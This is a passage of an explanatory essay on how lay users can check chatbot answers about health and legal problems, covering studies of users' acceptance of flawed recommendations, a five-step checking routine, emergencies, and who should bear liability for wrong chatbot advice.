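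People who had answered the chatbot's questions spent 55 seconds on average reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. They accepted 76 per cent of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61 per cent, and 52 per cent of the flawed ones, compared with 39 per cent. They were more accepting in general, but hardly any better at telling good recommendations from bad. Some of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations now matched their preferences. But they were also more likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the mistake concerned something the chatbot had asked about.

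For people to end up accepting fewer wrong answers, the questions must prevent enough errors to make up for the reduced care. If a share e of a chatbot's answers are wrong without questions and a share e′ are wrong with them, the acceptance rates found by Zheng and colleagues imply that the questions help when

$$0.52\,e' < 0.39\,e, \quad\text{or}\quad e' < 0.75\,e$$

To be worthwhile, the questions therefore have to remove at least a quarter of the errors. The figures from Breda and colleagues imply that follow-up questions removed more than a third of the missed diagnoses, so they seem worthwhile. The comparison is rough because people may read advice about chest pain more carefully than advice about a lock.

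### A checking routine for a lay user

A lay user can check an answer in five steps when a mistake could do serious harm. Nobody has tested all five steps together, and some are based on reasoning alone.

1. State the facts without suggesting an answer.
2. Ask what would make the problem urgent.
3. Ask what information is missing.
4. Open the cited source and read around the relevant passage.
5. Take irreversible steps, such as changing a medicine, only after a qualified person agrees.

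For the first step, the evidence for including the facts is stronger than the evidence for neutral wording. Many users in the Oxford trial left out something important. To avoid this, a lay person can use the list of questions that doctors learn for taking a medical history, as some of the chatbots that Breda and colleagues tested did. The list covers when and how the problem began, where it is, what it feels like, how bad it is, what makes it better or worse, and what other symptoms there are. Someone whose pain began suddenly will probably say so when asked how it began, even if he doesn't know why it matters. For a legal problem, an equivalent list might cover the dates, the documents and the court.

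The advice to leave one's own theory out of a question is based mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. Yun and colleagues found that the wording of a single question had only a small effect, but in DLawBench a model built a whole legal case on a client's mistaken theory. A user who asks "I have a migraine, how long should I lie down?" could lead a model into the same mistake, because the question assumes a diagnosis.

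A user can also ask for a chatbot's reasoning by asking what would make the problem urgent. The reply should list signs that the user can compare with what they see or feel. The user should also ask for the immediate action in one sentence, because chatbots can bury it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, criticises a reply to a dizzy person for leaving the one question needed at that moment until the end.

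Breda and colleagues provide indirect support for asking a chatbot what information is missing, since their chatbots were designed to request it. No experiment seems to have tested whether this works when the user has to prompt the chatbot to do so. It might have helped the tenant, because the chatbot could have asked for the date of the court's decision. The reply may still be wrong even if the user answers every question.

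The experiment by Irons and colleagues supports opening the source, at least to see whether the chatbot reported it correctly. Asking the same chatbot again is not a reliable check because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

The last step follows from the rule for when a check is worth the effort, since the possible loss is large and the person can't undo it. The qualified person has to hear the whole plan before it starts. Bowen Wan was already reducing her epilepsy medicine, and her doctor didn't know.

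A chatbot can help people prepare for that conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), another Google study, compared an ordinary chatbot with a structured version that helped patients list their questions and wrote a summary. Among the 802 adults in the study, 73.8 per cent of those surveyed after using the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0 per cent for the ordinary one. Clinicians also rated the structured version's preparation as more complete, but their ratings of individual chatbot conversations were not significantly linked to how prepared the patients felt. The study did not measure whether patients received better care.

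### When to stop asking

A severe headache that starts suddenly and comes with a stiff neck needs emergency care at once, so the student with the headache should not work through all five steps. He should call for help or have someone take him to hospital, even if the chatbot is still asking questions or has told him to lie down. Opening its sources or trying another chatbot would only delay his care.

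The student can do this without knowing which signs matter if he combines the first two steps in one message, describing what happened and asking what would make it an emergency. If the reply mentions a sudden start or a stiff neck, he has his answer and can stop asking. He shouldn't try this if he feels too ill to type.

A simple rule covers most such cases. An answer that recommends more urgent care than the person had planned is usually safe to follow without a check, but an answer that recommends waiting is not. This rule is reasoned from the size of the possible losses. It would lead to some unnecessary hospital visits, but these do much less harm than missing a brain bleed.

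### Who should carry the burden

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment disagreed about who should deal with the risks. Some blamed users for leaving things out or sharing too much, while one complained that "no one has yet decided who is liable if the AI is wrong".

AI companies' terms make users responsible for much of the checking. OpenAI's terms, as quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), require users to evaluate the output for accuracy and use human review where appropriate. A programmer who can run the code can reasonably be expected to do this, but a lay user asking about a headache often lacks the knowledge. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) argues that because providers control the model, they are avoiding their own responsibility when they assign all liability to users.

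Some courts have refused to let companies shift all the responsibility to users. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. In May 2026 a court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI search summaries had made about publishers. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the court rejected the argument that telling users to verify the results removes the company's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerned damage to reputation, so it may not apply to medical advice.

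DeVerna and colleagues advise users to be cautious and consult original sources, but they argue that reliability has to come from the developer because the public is poorly equipped to judge medical content. Their argument is strong when the task needs domain knowledge. For example, a developer can make a chatbot ask every user how quickly a headache began, so that users don't each have to know that this detail matters.

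They want chatbots to answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have approved. This might have kept bromide out of a man's diet, but it would not have prevented the dark-room advice, because an approved page about migraine could contain it too. They also want users to have a right to obtain their own conversations, and a system for reporting harm like the one for side effects of medicines. These would help, because the doctors who treated the bromide patient never saw what he had read.

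DeVerna and colleagues would also extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. This could make companies more careful, but it could also lead them to refuse questions or send nearly everyone to hospital. People with nobody else to ask would then lose useful advice, and emergency departments would see more patients.

Health services can't check millions of chatbot answers, but they can make it cheaper and quicker for users to check an answer themselves, for example by funding a free nurse line or paying pharmacists to answer the phone. This is also an inference, because none of these experiments varied how easily people could reach a clinician.

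Users still have to carry some of the burden, because only they can say what they feel, find the letter from the court or tell a doctor that they are already changing a dose. It is fair to expect this of most people, as long as the chatbot asks for the facts it needs and users can reach someone qualified before they act.
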